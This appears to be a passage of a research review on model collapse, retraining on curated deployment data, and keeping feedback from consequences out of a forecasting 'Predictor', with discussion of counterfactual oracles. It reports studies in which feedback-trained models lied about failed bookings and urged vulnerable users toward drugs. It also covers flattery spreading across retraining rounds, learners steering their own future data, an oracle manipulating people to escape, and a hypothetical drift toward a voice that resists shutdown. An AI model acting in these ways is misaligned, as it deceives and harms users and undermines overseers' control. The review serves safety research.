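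The samples were more alarming than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would never produce. The program generated each continuation with beam search, which looks for a highly probable passage instead of drawing one at random, and this may explain part of the shift toward probable text.

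Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on the new stories. In another, it trained on those and all the earlier ones, including the originals. For a model with 9 million parameters, the log loss on held-out original stories was:

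| Training data for each new model | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories so far | 1.82 | 1.74 | Not reported |
| New stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| New stories only, but more of them each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | Not reported |
| New stories only, sampled at a low temperature | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

Loss still rises in the third row, where the new collections are equally large, so extra data alone doesn't explain why accumulation helps. The last row shows how much the sampling method matters. At a low temperature, a model picks its most likely words more often than their predicted probabilities, so variety disappears quickly.

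A calculation for linear regression shows why accumulating data limits the error. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of new error, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the noise from round i affects only 1/i of the data and adds only 1/i² as much error as the first round. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first round's error, which never exceeds about 1.64 times that error. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that accumulation limits the error in almost every individual run, as well as on average.

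When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, the error still rose when they accumulated data, though much more slowly than when they replaced it. The generated faces kept major features but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### What later studies have settled

The dispute was partly over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped increasing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely if developers keep their old data and continue improving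 their datasets. They expect models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how quickly.

Suresh and colleagues' results show why rare content disappears first. In their simplest model of language, where each round replaces the data and the corpus is large, a word that appeared once in the original has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. A word that appeared ten times has an 82% chance, and one that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive. The words that appeared once and survive become about six times as common on average, which keeps the average frequency across all words that appeared once, including those lost, unchanged. A fact that only one web page mentions could disappear in the same way.

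How much fresh data does it take to prevent this? Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact answer for normal distributions. In their model, each new batch mixes real and synthetic values, nobody knows which are which, and the program fits everything collected so far. The estimates converge to the truth if, and only if, the following product, added up over all rounds, grows without limit:

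(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

With batches of equal size, the new batch's share of the data falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so any fixed share of real data in each batch, even 1%, is enough for the estimates to converge. If the real share also falls as 1/t, the sum stays finite and the estimates never fully converge. Even if all later data are synthetic, though, a program that keeps its original 100 measurements loses at most 2% of the variance on average. If each new batch replaces the earlier data, it loses 63% in 100 rounds.

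Convergence can be very slow, though. The estimated mean improves at the same rate as with purely real data if less than half of each batch is synthetic, but more slowly if more than half is. At 90% synthetic, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times when all the data are real. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still see value in detecting and filtering out synthetic data.

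*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) finds that the long-run result depends on whether any external source, however minor, keeps contributing samples. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as the model that produced the data learns only from stable sources. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, for example, even the "real" data were synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, but the stories were fixed and remained available to every later model.

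Larger experiments have mostly covered one round of synthetic data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some trained on web pages rephrased by another model, and others on textbooks written from scratch by a model. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss as ordinary pages alone with a fifth to a tenth as much training. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave notably worse results. Rephrasing starts from a real page and can keep its facts, which may explain the difference. These experiments give little evidence about what would happen after ten rounds.

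### How much of the web is machine-written?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% range 22.9% to 24.4%). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They corrected the estimate for errors made by AI-text detectors, using pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and texts of known origin to estimate how often they miss AI writing.

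The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. Most of the increase came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organizations. Among the best-connected sites, including the Internet Archive and major institutions, the share was 11.6%, compared with 27.5% among the least connected. Visokay and colleagues also cite a study that detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025.

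These figures count pages rather than words, and they include pages that a person wrote and a language model only revised. Developers also filter what they collect, so the share in their training data may be quite different. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, learning starts to slow when the AI-generated share of each new batch of data reaches one-half. The overall figure of 24% is below that, but it includes pages from before chatbots existed, so the share among new pages is probably higher. If the current pace continued, half of all pages would contain AI text by late 2029.

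### When the training text is about AI

The web also contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how chatbots might deceive people. A language model playing an AI assistant may draw on this writing to predict what an assistant would do, so descriptions of bad behavior could come true.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action in 4,174 scenarios. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671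 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503.

| Training text | Unsafe choices in scenarios like those in the documents | Unsafe choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios. The evidence for harm is weaker. Documents about bad behavior raised unsafe choices by only 6 points, to about chance level, and had no effect in the other scenarios. Removing discussion of AI from the pretraining data reduced unsafe choices, which suggests that ordinary web text contributes to them, but the filter was broad and removed 9% of the data.

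Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models into chatbots in the same way. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI made unsafe choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model whose training data included text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one, so the small harm from that text had disappeared. This is one study of fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, and behavior in real use may differ.

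The experiment shows that text about AI can push a model's behavior in a particular direction. That direction came from the documents, which the researchers had specified should be either good or bad, rather than from any reward for the consequences of the model's answers. The experiment doesn't cover a full feedback loop, in which a model misbehaves, people write about it, and the next model learns from what they wrote.

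### Drift without selection

Once a predictor's outputs enter its training data, its target depends on what it happened to produce before. If the forecaster had drawn "dry" instead of "rain" for the eleventh day, its target for the twelfth would be different. Training on these outputs also violates Bengio and colleagues' assumption that deployed answers don't influence the dataset.

But unfiltered sampling doesn't favor any particular result. Starting from 0.3, the average forecast over many runs stays at 0.3, whether the forecaster keeps its old record or replaces it. Incentives don't affect the drift either. If a newspaper earned more whenever concerts sold out, a record of invented concerts would drift in the same way, because the calculation doesn't include the money. Biologists similarly distinguish genetic drift, in which chance alone can spread a gene through a small population, from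 natural selection, which is needed to produce a complex organ such as an eye.

The sampling method can push the forecasts in a particular direction. If the forecaster always writes down its most likely answer, every invented day is dry and the forecast chance of rain falls toward 0. Beam search and low temperatures have a similar effect on text, favoring whatever was already common, regardless of what it leads to. The real weather hasn't changed, so the forecasts get worse, and a developer can discover this by testing them on real data. On the collected data, the forecaster can look like one that steers events to make them predictable, because in both cases the forecasts become confident and the loss falls.

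A model could still acquire a goal by chance. Suppose 1% of a language model's text is in the voice of a character who wants to avoid being switched off, and that share changes at random with each round of training. If each round's outputs replace the previous training data, the voice has a 1% chance of eventually making up all of the text and a 99% chance of vanishing. Words and facts much rarer than the voice would mostly disappear first, so the model should become noticeably less accurate well before it acquires the goal. The voice's chance of taking over would be higher if people were more likely to publish text written in it than other text.

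## When does deployment feedback bring consequences back into training?

A model that learns from its own unfiltered outputs drifts in no particular direction. But people usually save the answers they like and delete the others, so a developer who later collects text from the web gets disproportionately more of the answers people liked. Each new model can fit a fixed dataset, with no reward in its training, while successive models move steadily toward whatever people approve of.

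Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 1% of its answers and is plain in the other 99%. Users are twice as likely to keep a flattering answer as a plain one, and each new model matches the distribution of kept answers exactly. The odds of flattery then double every round, from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven rounds, when about 56% of answers flatter. After ten rounds the share is 91%. If users had instead been twice as likely to keep plain answers, flattery would have fallen to about one answer in 13,000 after seven rounds.

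Each developer in this series minimizes log loss on records that existed before training began, and the best model for those records reproduces their proportions. Users' approval influences each new model through the data. If users keep 40% of flattering answers and 20% of plain ones, the overall share of answers they keep rises from 20% to 31% over the seven rounds, even though nobody trained the chatbot to increase it.

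### Retraining on what people keep

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) develops the general theory. In its model, a user sees several outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r measures how much the user likes that output. The developer never sees r. If the user chooses among very many outputs, one round of retraining multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r) and renormalizes.

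This is the success posterior from control as inference, with the previous model as the prior. As in the earlier two-answer example, the rewards add up across rounds, so t rounds give the same model as fine-tuning the first model once with reward r and a KL penalty of β = 1/t. In the chatbot example, flattery has a reward of log 2, and seven rounds correspond to β = 1/7. The effective penalty for moving away from the original model weakens with every release, although nobody decided to weaken it.

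Choosing among fewer outputs slows the process. With four options, as in the image generator Midjourney, the chatbot would take ten rounds instead of seven to reach 56%.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). The gains stop when all remaining outputs have the highest reward that the first model could reach. Under exact fitting, selection can therefore only amplify outputs the first model could already produce, so it could not make a chatbot start flattering users if the first model never did.

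They tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated user who liked airplanes kept 2,500 of them for retraining. Within ten rounds the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes. Another simulated user selected for apparent quality, preferring images that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever they showed. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

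Keeping original data in the mix limits the effect. When two-thirds of the training mixture was original photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, though the average reward still rose for a while. The chatbot example shows how much the proportion matters. Suppose every round mixes kept answers with original ones, of which 1% flatter:

| Original answers in each round's data | Share of flattering answers in the long run |
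|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.9% |
| Half | 7% |
| One-tenth | 80% |

As long as flattery is rare, selection doubles its share among the kept answers. If those answers make up more than half of the data, the doubling outweighs the dilution by the rest, and flattery spreads.

Users may misreport their preferences, and those preferences may change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies what happens when someone manipulates the selection of training data, and finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, so repeated retraining can change what people like as well as what the model gives them.

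### Why fitting filtered data raises the reward

Let R be 1 for an answer that someone keeps and 0 for one that nobody keeps. The value of a new policy is the average of R over its own answers. It can also be computed from the old policy's answers, by weighting each with the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Any positive number x is at least 1 + log x, so

V(new) ≥ E_old[ R × (1 + log(new/old)) ]

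Fitting the kept answers with log loss maximizes the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when the new and old policies are the same, so the best fit can't have a lower value than the old policy. Qin and Springenberg (2025) make this connection in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds on it. As the policies move apart, the bound gets looser and estimates the new policy's real value less accurately. Fresh answers from the new policy make the bound tight again, which is why repeating the cycle helps.

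In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used the cycle deliberately. Their language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They kept up to ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tuned on those, and repeated the process. Accuracy on new problems reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. They derived the method from the same success variable that control as inference uses.

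Each round fine-tuned the original pretrained network, not the previous round's. Only the data linked the rounds, but that was enough to preserve the loop. On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted a small set of problems.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case in which the data distribution is fixed and doesn't depend on the model. A single training run may look like this case to a developer, even when the previous model wrote the data.

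### Repeated deployment as an outer loop

Singh and colleagues ran all the rounds themselves. But when a company releases a model, the public writes the prompts, discards bad answers and publishes good ones, and a later model trains on the published answers. This process forms an outer loop around individual training runs, and the loop can itself optimize for results. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that this has already happened, since GPT-3.5 trained on web data that included text people had made with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

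They simulated the process with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, on three kinds of planning puzzle with 1,000 tasks each: restacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes around a warehouse. A program stood in for the users and kept only valid plans. If several models had solved the same task, it kept the shortest plan. The next model trained on everything the program had kept so far.

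After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% for the blocks, 401% for the rovers and 196% for the boxes. For the blocks, they also ran a version that kept every attempt, valid or not:

| Generation | Tasks solved with filtering | Tasks solved without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| First | 109.6 | 71.0 |
| Third | 148.6 | 84.3 |
| Fifth | 154.0 | 79.3 |

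The filtered version did better than the unfiltered one with far less data (356 examples in the last round, compared with 4,017). Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement that came without a filter to practice with the puzzle format. The filter accounts for the rest. Later models also found longer plans, up to about 35 steps for the blocks, where the original model had mostly stopped at 20. Exact fitting could not have produced plans that the first model never made, so the networks generalized from the easy successes to harder tasks. However, the models trained on solutions to the same tasks used to measure their progress, so the scores don't show how they would do on new ones.

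Corrêa and colleagues prove that a training step on valid answers from the current model points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones. Answers from earlier models need extra weighting to correct for their different probabilities. The filter supplies the shift term in the gradient introduced earlier, although the developer's code contains only an ordinary log loss.

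They see a safety problem in this hidden reward. A developer can inspect a reward function before using it, but nobody wrote down the one users apply when they decide what to share, and it may work against the model's safety training. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is in practice, because a program that checks plans applies the same standard every time, whereas people share text for many reasons, including to mock it.

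### Incentives that only the outer loop can see

A predictor can also lower its loss by changing whom or what it has to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when training would teach it to do so in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if some behavior would improve the score, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn that behavior even with ample training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the loss function stays the same.

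In one small test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. That prediction adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and lowers the next one. In a second small test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. By defecting, it gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The agent's training counts only the current reward, so it should always defect, and cooperation is a sign that it is giving up current reward to get more later.

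Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner was still trained without regard to the future, but those that happened to have made their own tasks easier scored better and so were more likely to be copied.

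Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes failed even without an outer loop by learning to cooperate. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so its past moves were mostly cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5. It therefore credited its current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. This resembles the self-delusion of a model that treats its own actions as evidence.

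In a larger simulation, a news recommender learned to predict which articles users would click. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training selected for accurate predictions, not for clicks or time spent reading. It made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed their users less with population-based training than without it.

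Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its task easier, another would benefit. This brought failures in the small tests close to the normal level, except in some small populations. It did not work in the recommender simulation.

The result for ordinary training is encouraging for safety arguments based on the training objective, since a learner can have an opportunity to steer its data without learning to use that opportunity. But this protection depended on the whole training procedure. A team that adds automated tuning to make a predictor more accurate could remove the protection without changing the loss function.

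### What language models have learned from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they updated the model and collected new ratings. The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in most of the test situations. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging therapy chatbot users who wanted to hear that they should take drugs to do so.

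In one version, only 2% of the therapy users were gullible enough to reward such answers. The model learned to recognize them from how they described themselves and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase. Preliminary experiments with a filter-and-refit method like Singh and colleagues' cycle gave similar results. Other language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues call one of the set-ups unrealistic, so the experiments show that such training can teach this behavior but not how often it does.

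*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated sales, elections and social media, where models that became better at winning over an audience also behaved worse. Fine-tuning only on the answers the audience preferred had about the same average effect on bad behavior as also training on the audience's comments.

Self-training can worsen a model's behavior without selecting worse answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), models trained on labels they had produced themselves, and harmful compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs. The paper found no sign that the labeling methods picked worse answers from the available candidates. It attributes the change mainly to a difference between the labels as a whole and the model's usual outputs.

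These studies leave Krueger and colleagues' question partly open. Each simulated conversation in Williams and colleagues' experiments starts with a new user, so the model can learn to manipulate the current user but not to make users easier to please in later conversations. Testing for this longer-term effect in a real product would be difficult because users also change for other reasons. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) trained 81 models to study how prompts to a deployed system change over time. A developer who notices such a change would need a comparison group to know whether the model had caused it.

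### How much each route carries

Deployment can feed back into training in several ways, which differ in how much they reveal about which results people want. Passive logs reveal the least. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes an example involving NeuralOS, a model that predicts what a computer screen will show after a mouse movement or keystroke. Its developers collected 746 sequences from real users over 14 days, fed them into a fine-tuning run already under way, and kept updating the public version as it improved. If developers keep every sequence, the logs don't rank the results. The logs can still depend on the model's earlier behavior, and retraining on them can settle at a fixed point.

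Filtered logs add people's choices to the training data. Midjourney users see four images and ask for a larger version of the one they like. Ferbach and colleagues point out that JourneyDB, a public training dataset, contains only the enlarged images. Each choice among four carries up to two bits of information about taste, which is very little for one user but adds up to a great deal across millions.

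Realized outcomes can enter training as labels or as scores. A label records that a concert sold out, while a score records how well a forecast did. Only selection by score rewards a model for making concerts easier to predict. Recommender systems are the most familiar case of deployment feedback entering training. As Williams and colleagues note, developers commonly collect users' reactions to a system's recommendations and then retrain it.

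A company can also use deployment results to choose among checkpoints or products. Picking the best of ten versions every month for a year conveys up to 40 bits of information. Williams and colleagues kept the checkpoint that earned the most approval from their simulated users, which they expect developers to do in practice. These choices convey less information than a large filtered log, but each can depend on results that take weeks to appear and that a log of individual answers rarely captures, such as whether customers renew a subscription.

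Direct reward from users gives each answer its own rating and identifies the answers people disliked, which a filtered log leaves out. Williams and colleagues cite documented cases of companies that deploy a chatbot, collect feedback and retrain it. Newer methods don't need a rating button. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the message a user sends after an answer. It compares the probabilities the model gave the words of its answer with those it would have given if it had already seen that message, and trains the model toward the second set. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) also learns from follow-up messages, but tries to limit what the model learns from each one to the situations where it applies.

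Many experiments with real conversations have used old logs, which limits the feedback to a single round. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trained on fixed data, but predicts major gains if a deployed model learns continually from its users.

Feedback can make training depend on the consequences of the answers in one stage but not in another. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) first trains a model to produce answers that fit a given piece of feedback, whether praise or criticism. This is posterior matching, and someone who wanted bad answers could get them from the same model by entering criticism. The next stage always enters praise, collects new feedback on the resulting answers and retrains the model, which makes the preference for praise part of the training process.

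### Can deployment results join a later dataset?

LawZero's proposal for Scientist AI has to address deployment feedback because a Predictor that never learned from new events would soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues keep the dataset fixed during a training run. If someone later observes the effects of the Predictor's answers, those observations may be added to the dataset for a later run, labeled like any other record.

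The Predictor's answers can influence these later records. When the next run begins, the old answers and their effects are part of the past, which no permitted relabelling may change. The proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant applies to each run separately, so it holds for the new run but doesn't limit what can happen over a series of runs.

In the simplest case, the new records are ordinary evidence. Suppose the Scaffold prints the fixed-point forecast of 0.6 for 100 concerts, and 60 of them sell out. If the dataset includes every concert along with the printed forecast, the next Predictor learns how fans respond to a forecast of 0.6. It can still give 0.3 for a concert that nobody forecasts, because the old record supports this. If the records leave out the forecasts, the next Predictor may wrongly infer that concerts have become more popular, but this error wouldn't favor anyone's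 wishes.

The flattery example doesn't carry over directly to the Predictor either. A chatbot copies the answers that users kept, whereas the Predictor is supposed to treat its predecessor's answers as statements from a particular source. It should therefore treat a thousand flattering answers in the dataset as facts about the older system rather than imitate their style.

Selective records are more dangerous when forecasts influence events. Suppose a promoter who likes full halls supplies the data and submits sold-out concerts at twice the rate of other concerts. A forecaster that retrains on each new batch without correcting for this selection settles at a forecast of 0.84, which raises the real chance of a sell-out to 0.72. If the promoter preferred empty halls and submitted concerts that didn't sell out at twice the rate, the forecast would settle at 0.28 and the real chance at 0.44.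 Each training run fits a fixed set of true records, but the promoter's preference still changes how often concerts sell out.

If the forecasts had no influence on attendance, the promoter's habit would bias them without making the halls any fuller. With 30% of concerts selling out, the forecaster would print 0.46 after every batch.

A Predictor that knew about the promoter's habit could correct for it and return to 0.6. Bengio and colleagues' model of record selection allows for this correction. Their analysis excludes deliberate attempts to steer the Predictor through data selection, and they consider such selection very unlikely to happen by accident. That seems too optimistic for deployment data. The promoter can steer the Predictor without intending to if nobody records the habit, and people routinely report successes more often than failures.

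We can extend the test for a preference in a training target to a series of runs. We hold fixed everything that happened after deployment, reverse which results the people in charge wanted, and check whether the next run would be different. It would be different if the promoter chooses which concerts enter the record, but not if every concert does.

The same test applies to decisions that don't change the dataset. Suppose a company follows the rules in every training run, but chooses the next prior, network design or data supplier based on how much money the last Predictor made. The formal requirement covers only choices within a training process, so it could miss this. The paper's informal description does cover it, because it also bars deployment outcomes from shaping "the selection of future Predictors."

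Bengio and colleagues address the related worry that a Predictor might try to manipulate the data its successors will learn from. They argue that the current run can't reward such attempts because it trains on a fixed dataset. This is right for a single run. Krueger and colleagues' plain learners behaved consistently with this, but their population-based results show how selection among learners could undermine the argument. If a team compared several lines of Predictors after deployment and continued the most successful one, it would favor any line that had made its own future data easier to predict.

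The answer also depends on how long a run lasts. The NeuralOS developers added data and released new versions while training continued, so no clear point separated one run from the next. One could even describe an ordinary policy-gradient method as a long series of one-step runs, each with a fixed dataset that includes the results of the previous step. Starting a new run therefore doesn't by itself turn feedback into evidence.

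## How can feedback from consequences be kept out, and at what cost?

Feedback can reach a predictor through its data, its training scores, the choice of which version to keep and the software that releases its answers. A developer who wants to keep feedback out has to block all four routes. Most of the measures for doing this are easy to state, but each has drawbacks, and nobody has yet measured how large these are in total for the Scientist AI design.

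### Fixing and labelling the data

The simplest measure is to take a snapshot of the data before training and keep it unchanged until the run ends. The new model's answers can't influence data collected before the model existed, but older models' answers can, so the developer also needs to know where each item came from.

The source labels that Bengio and colleagues require let the Predictor weigh sources by their reliability. They also offer some protection against sabotage, because a false claim on a web page counts only as a claim that appeared there. An attack on the labelling software could still succeed.

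The system's own earlier answers need particular care, because the 2026 rules count the output of a computation as a fact, and a forecast is such an output. A carelessly written program could therefore store "the chance of a sell-out is 0.6" as a fact, when the fact is only that an earlier Predictor gave 0.6.

A developer can log every released answer and search new data for copies. This search finds repeated text, but it can't detect a forecast's effect on concert attendance, because attendance data don't show whether fans had read the forecast. The developer therefore also has to match the log with outcomes, including those of concerts for which the software withheld a forecast.

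Similar rules cover material that the system looks up while answering. The Scaffold may search databases or run programs, as long as new documents are labelled first and serve only as background to the question. If a trained component chooses the searches, its success must be measured by how much they improve the fit to the posterior, not by some effect in the world.

### Scores and saved versions

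Training scores must not depend on any outcome that the system could have affected. One way to ensure this is to hold back data on concerts from before the newspaper printed any forecasts, and test how well the model predicts those concerts from earlier records. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could adapt existing models by having them predict past events from older data.

The team also has to use fixed data to choose between saved versions of the network. Suppose version A has a log loss of 0.61 on the held-back concerts and version B has 0.62, but B did better on last month's published forecasts. The team must keep A. B may be the better forecaster, or its forecasts may have made the concerts easier to predict, and the team can't tell which from last month's score alone.

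No new test cases of this kind appear once everyone reads the forecasts. A team that keeps comparing versions on the same past concerts will also start to favor versions that happen to do well on those concerts.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Some designs allow new outcomes into training. Hudson's zero-sum scoring does so by cancelling the gain from influence. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed scoring only answers that had no chance to influence anything. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximizes reward, and could give at least one answer that would get people to release it.

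Their "counterfactual oracle" first gives its answer. A random draw then determines whether people will see it. If they will, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. Otherwise an automatic judge waits for the event and scores the hidden answer. The reward is

I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't, S is a proper scoring rule, F is the outcome and o is the answer. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads o, which doesn't depend on o. Even an oracle that fully maximizes its reward therefore has nothing to gain from steering the outcome. For the concert, it would answer 0.3.

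Scoring only the hidden answers leaves the oracle with few to learn from. If the newspaper asks 10,000 questions and hides 1% of the answers, about 100 get a score, and the oracle learns nothing from the rest. The last column below gives the standard error if the oracle had to estimate a 30% sell-out rate from the scored cases alone.

| Share of answers hidden | Answers scored | Answers people can read | Standard error |
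|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.006 |

Hiding answers can also do harm. If doctors in the intensive care example gave extra care only in response to a forecast, hiding the forecasts for 100 high-risk patients would raise expected deaths from 20 to 90.

Another drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but its users do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. If the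 network's forecasts exactly match the original profits, which range from 0 to 25, its root-mean-square error on published forecasts is about 4.4.

Sometimes people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants warnings that turn out false because people acted on them.

### How the protection can fail

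Hidden answers must not leak, because even a small chance of a leak can reward the oracle for manipulating people. Suppose the oracle changes its concert forecast from 0.300 to 0.301, and a leaked 0.301 would somehow lead people to keep the hall from filling. The change adds one millionth to the expected squared error, but a leak would reduce the error by about 0.12. The change therefore lowers the expected error if the probability of a leak is above about 1 in 120,000. The example is contrived, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case is a system that could find such messages. For the same reason, the automatic judge must be impossible to manipulate.

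The hidden cases must also resemble the published ones. Choosing the hidden cases at random ensures that the questions are alike, but people may behave differently when an answer is hidden. An oracle learns whether a medical treatment works only if someone still tests the treatment without seeing the answer. People who don't get an answer may also look for one elsewhere. Suppose the newspaper responds to a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle, and almost always prints that oracle's answer of 0.3. The chance of a sell-out is then about 0.45, so the first oracle learns to answer 0.45. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the same question again.

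The draw must also be unpredictable. An oracle that knew people would read its answer would have no incentive to be accurate, because answers that people read are not rewarded.

Published answers can still change the world in ways that affect the scores of later hidden answers. The oracle gains nothing from this if each question is a separate episode. But choosing among oracles by their scores over a year could bring back the incentive to influence later scores, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

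In the 2021 design, answers go unread only in the system's planning model, so people can still read all the real ones. The forecasts are then only as accurate as that model's predictions of what would happen without them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers thought to be safe. This limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to choose answers that make themselves true. An oracle that has to name next week's best-performing stock could still choose a stock that will rise because investors trust the oracle.

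Bengio and colleagues took inspiration from related work on disconnecting an AI system from the effects of its answers. But that work is meant to contain a system that may already have goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train a Predictor that never develops any.

### Who chooses among forecasts that would all come true?

Once the Predictor is in use, the Scaffold has to choose among forecasts that would each come true, such as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in the bank example. Bengio and colleagues accept explicit, audited criteria for this choice, including fit to the fixed data, results on fixed tests, how closely a forecast matches its own result, and predicted harm.

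The first three don't help with the bank, because all three forecasts come from the same Predictor and each would match its own result exactly. Selecting for low predicted harm gives 0.1, which most people would probably approve of, but the software has then chosen calm over a bank run. An owner who had bet against the bank could use the same Predictor with a rule that picks 0.9. The design moves the choice among outcomes from the Predictor to code that people can inspect, but someone still has to decide which outcomes that code should favor.

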